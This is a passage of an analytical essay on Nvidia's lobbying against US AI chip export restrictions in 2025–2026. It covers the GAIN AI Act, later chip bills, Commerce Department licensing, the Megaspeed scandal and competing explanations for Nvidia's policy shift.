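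*Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics, called this a "massive lobbying win". Nvidia lobbied against the act, and Bloomberg reported that the White House did too. It is less clear that Nvidia's efforts decided the outcome, because negotiators often drop provisions that only one chamber has passed, Sacks favoured wider chip sales anyway, and independent analysts had their own objections. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argued that the act would restrict even older chips that posed no threat to national security.

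Senator Jim Banks, the Republican who led the bill, told Huang at the 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it. Nvidia spent roughly that much on all its federal lobbying in 2025, so it presumably spent less on this one bill.

### Companies that gain from restrictions

Two of Nvidia's largest customers sided against it on the GAIN AI Act. Microsoft publicly supported the bill, and officials at Amazon's cloud business privately told Senate staff that they did too, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). The AI laboratory Anthropic also backed it. Meta and Google took no position.

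A cloud company waiting for chips gains directly if Nvidia has to serve it before a Chinese competitor. The act would also have let American cloud companies that BIS designated as "trusted" install chips they owned in data centres abroad, outside the countries of concern, without the usual licences. They would have had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and undergo annual checks. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic favoured this clause, which fits Stigler's theory that companies seek regulation that benefits them. The remote-access rule of November 2026 contains a related exemption for companies with American headquarters, though no evidence shows that the cloud companies asked for it.

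AI laboratories have a different interest from chip sellers. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories, which are short of computing power, so chip controls also help them by holding back competitors. This doesn't make their security arguments insincere, just as Nvidia's profits don't make its arguments false. The laboratories have not all taken the same side. In September 2026 Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that includes Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, because the group had asked Congress to remove three chip bills from the next defence bill, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

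Nvidia's rivals benefit from a rule mainly if it restricts Nvidia and not them. AMD gains little from controls on chip sales to China, because the same limits apply to its chips. Google and Amazon are better placed, because the priority certificate in the GAIN AI Act did not cover chips that a company designs and makes only for its own use. Huawei has the most to gain in China from American restrictions, but it is in no position to lobby Congress for them.

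Nvidia faces more organised opposition than in Olson's simplest case, where the other side is only a scattered public. Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, more than Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), and the two spent almost the same in the third. Anthropic's spending also covered other subjects, including child safety and electricity costs. Non-profit groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation also campaigned for the GAIN AI Act.

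These allies mostly want to keep chips from China. A limit on dangerous use by anyone would apply to the American clouds and laboratories themselves, so they have much less reason to fund a campaign for it.

### The chip bills of 2026

The sponsors tried again with three bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict exports of the most advanced chips and let Congress intervene in some licence decisions. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and the Chip Security Act would require checks against smuggling.

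The first of these passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, despite Sacks's opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). As introduced, it gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences by passing a joint resolution. Later versions went further. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. These accounts may differ because negotiators were still changing the text.

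In early December all three bills were on course to be included in the final defence bill. The GAIN AI Act had failed at that stage a year before. Nvidia had spent more on lobbying in 2026 than in any earlier year, formed a political action committee and hired a former Commerce Department official to run its external affairs. Yet it appeared to be doing no better than in 2025, which suggests that money alone does not decide such contests.

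By then, the Megaspeed scandal had made chip exports front-page news. The White House had also supplied technical advice on the bills instead of campaigning against them, though it had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times. The contrast between the two years supports the theory's prediction about public attention, but it does not show whether attention or the president's position caused the change. The bills already had broad support in Congress before the scandal.

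Sellers still got some details changed. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. The later version lets them apply for permission, which Eastland calls a small win for the equipment makers. According to the theory, companies are likely to do well on technical questions such as maintenance clauses.

### Access to the Commerce Department

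Nvidia's influence on licensing is harder to establish than its influence on bills, because officials decide on licences in private. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, released licensing records showing that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

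The records show what the department approved but not why, and CBS relies on unnamed sources for the reasons. Two of them said that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, at times called Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, several times a day. A former official said that the department had come to put the company's success ahead of national security. Nvidia replied that Teter is "forthright" and engages respectfully. Frequent calls would show that Nvidia had access to the officials, but not that it controlled the outcome.

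According to a New York Times report summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Critics suspect that Nvidia got the agents called off, but a company trying to end an investigation would not normally want criminal prosecutors to take it over. House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia shares associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, and have announced no finding.

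The department's public defence of its record is brief. A spokesman said that it had followed proper procedure.

### Who wrote the remote-access rule

In its press notice for the remote-access rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy, although the rule came out in Kessler's name.

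WilmerHale read the wording as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*, which relays the South China Morning Post, reports that Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called it unprecedented for BIS to distance itself in this way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US trade representative's office had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. Commerce added it on 23 November.

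The notice is good evidence that the departments disagreed but weak evidence of why. Nvidia may have captured the department it deals with most while the others stayed independent, but Trump said Lutnick may have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a confrontation with China. The United States had a trade truce to protect and had suspended another export rule to protect it. The Treasury has also not always been the stricter department, since Bessent presented the 15 per cent share of H20 sales as a model in 2025.

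### Nvidia from October to December 2026

Official inquiries concern Huang's private life only because it involved Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed while it was buying Nvidia chips. US officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence, but nobody has publicly proven those links, and Beijing denies them.

- 29 October: The New York Times reported the suspicion and her close relationship with Jensen Huang.
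- 12 November: Huang resigned, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. Three House committee chairmen asked Huang and Teter for interviews.
- 17 November: Kress told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. The company announced a board committee on national security and export controls, made up only of independent directors.
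- 19 November: California's attorney general served Nvidia with a subpoena, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026).
- 23 November: The board reinstated Huang, six days after saying that it did not intend to. It also announced a new post of chief compliance officer.
- 30 November: Nvidia added a vice president for intelligence and national security, required foreign neoclouds to use its tracking software, and supported a statute to authorise the remote-access rule.
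- 3 December: Huang was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on export controls.

Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed the directors to take Huang back, according to Lau and colleagues. The board said that "senior levels" of the government had given it confidence that his return posed no security risk. NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026) reports that Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. The theory of industry influence describes companies pressing officials, but in this case officials also pressed a company. Their intervention made serious punishment by the administration look less likely, although the criminal investigation of Megaspeed continued.

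The compliance officer's reporting line changed slightly within a week. As of 23 November, the officer was to report to a committee of the board, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, President 'effective immediately'* (2026). Under the 30 November announcement, the officer reports to the chief executive and the board. The officer can still take bad news directly to the board, but now also answers to the chief executive, whose dealings with a customer are under inquiry.

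In the same announcement, Nvidia said that it had "always supported first and best access" for American and allied customers. At the hearing, Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had campaigned against a bill to guarantee such access. Huang replied that he did not recall calling the bill detrimental and did not know its details. A company can consistently favour serving Americans first and oppose the bill's certificate, which would have blocked sales to China during a shortage, but Huang would find it hard to make that argument without knowing the bill's details.

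Tim Scott, chairman of the committee that held the hearing, told Nvidia to preserve all its records on the subject. He also said the committee would explore a request from Senator Pete Ricketts to subpoena the board, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*.

### Three explanations for the change

Nvidia may have changed course because it expected heavier penalties, of which fines were the smaller part. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in November and had promised investigations, which they could begin in January with subpoena power. Congress was also writing new limits on Nvidia's sales. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned. Most of that loss probably reflects the value investors place on Huang, since the shares recovered when he returned, but the board had seen how much one doubtful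 customer could cost the company.

The dates fit this explanation well. The board committee came five days after the resignation, and the tracking requirement came three days before the hearing. Nvidia had known since at least May 2025, when the Commerce Department asked it for sales records, that the government was looking into Megaspeed, but it had not taken most of these steps.

Sales to China may also have become worth less to Nvidia. Stopping the licensed sales cost it at most about $1.2 billion of its $86.6 billion quarterly gross profit, or 1.4 per cent, and less if other customers could use the same parts. Chinese regulators were holding up most imports anyway. But these sales had at least doubled in the latest quarter, so it would be odd to end them then for commercial reasons alone. The Straits Times reports that Kress did not say why the shipments were ending. The decision may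 have come before the resignation. The low value of sales to China also cannot explain why Nvidia began tracking chips in Malaysia or hiring compliance staff.

The third possibility is that Nvidia's leaders came to see the danger differently. Harvey Jones, the board's new chairman, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", which describes a business problem more than a harm. In his Senate statement, Huang still argued for building the world's AI on American technology. Neither remark shows whether their views changed, because a company facing investigations has legal reasons not to admit that its earlier sales were dangerous.

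Expected penalties explain the timing best, and the low value of the China sales explains why Nvidia could afford to give them up. There is little sign so far of a changed view of the risk. The three explanations lead to different predictions:

| If this happens | Feared penalties | Low value of China sales | Changed view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing allows large imports and Washington still licenses them | Nvidia stays out while inquiries continue | Nvidia sells again | Nvidia stays out |
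| The inquiries end without charges | Nvidia relaxes its checks | No effect on the checks | Nvidia keeps its checks |
| The shortage ends | Nvidia stays strict if Congress is still watching | Nvidia presses for access to China | Nvidia still refuses doubtful buyers |

The records that Scott told Nvidia to keep could answer part of the question sooner. If board papers show that Nvidia was already planning in September to end the China shipments, the scandal did not cause that decision. AMD is another comparison, because it faced the same Chinese regulators and the same 25 per cent charge but not the Megaspeed inquiry. If AMD also stopped shipping to China, the state of the Chinese market is the more likely reason.

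If Nvidia extended the tracking requirement to American neoclouds' data centres abroad, that would reveal little about its motives, because the Chip Security Act would require checks on exported chips anyway. Checks stricter than the bill requires would be better evidence of its motives, since fear of penalties would explain them less well.
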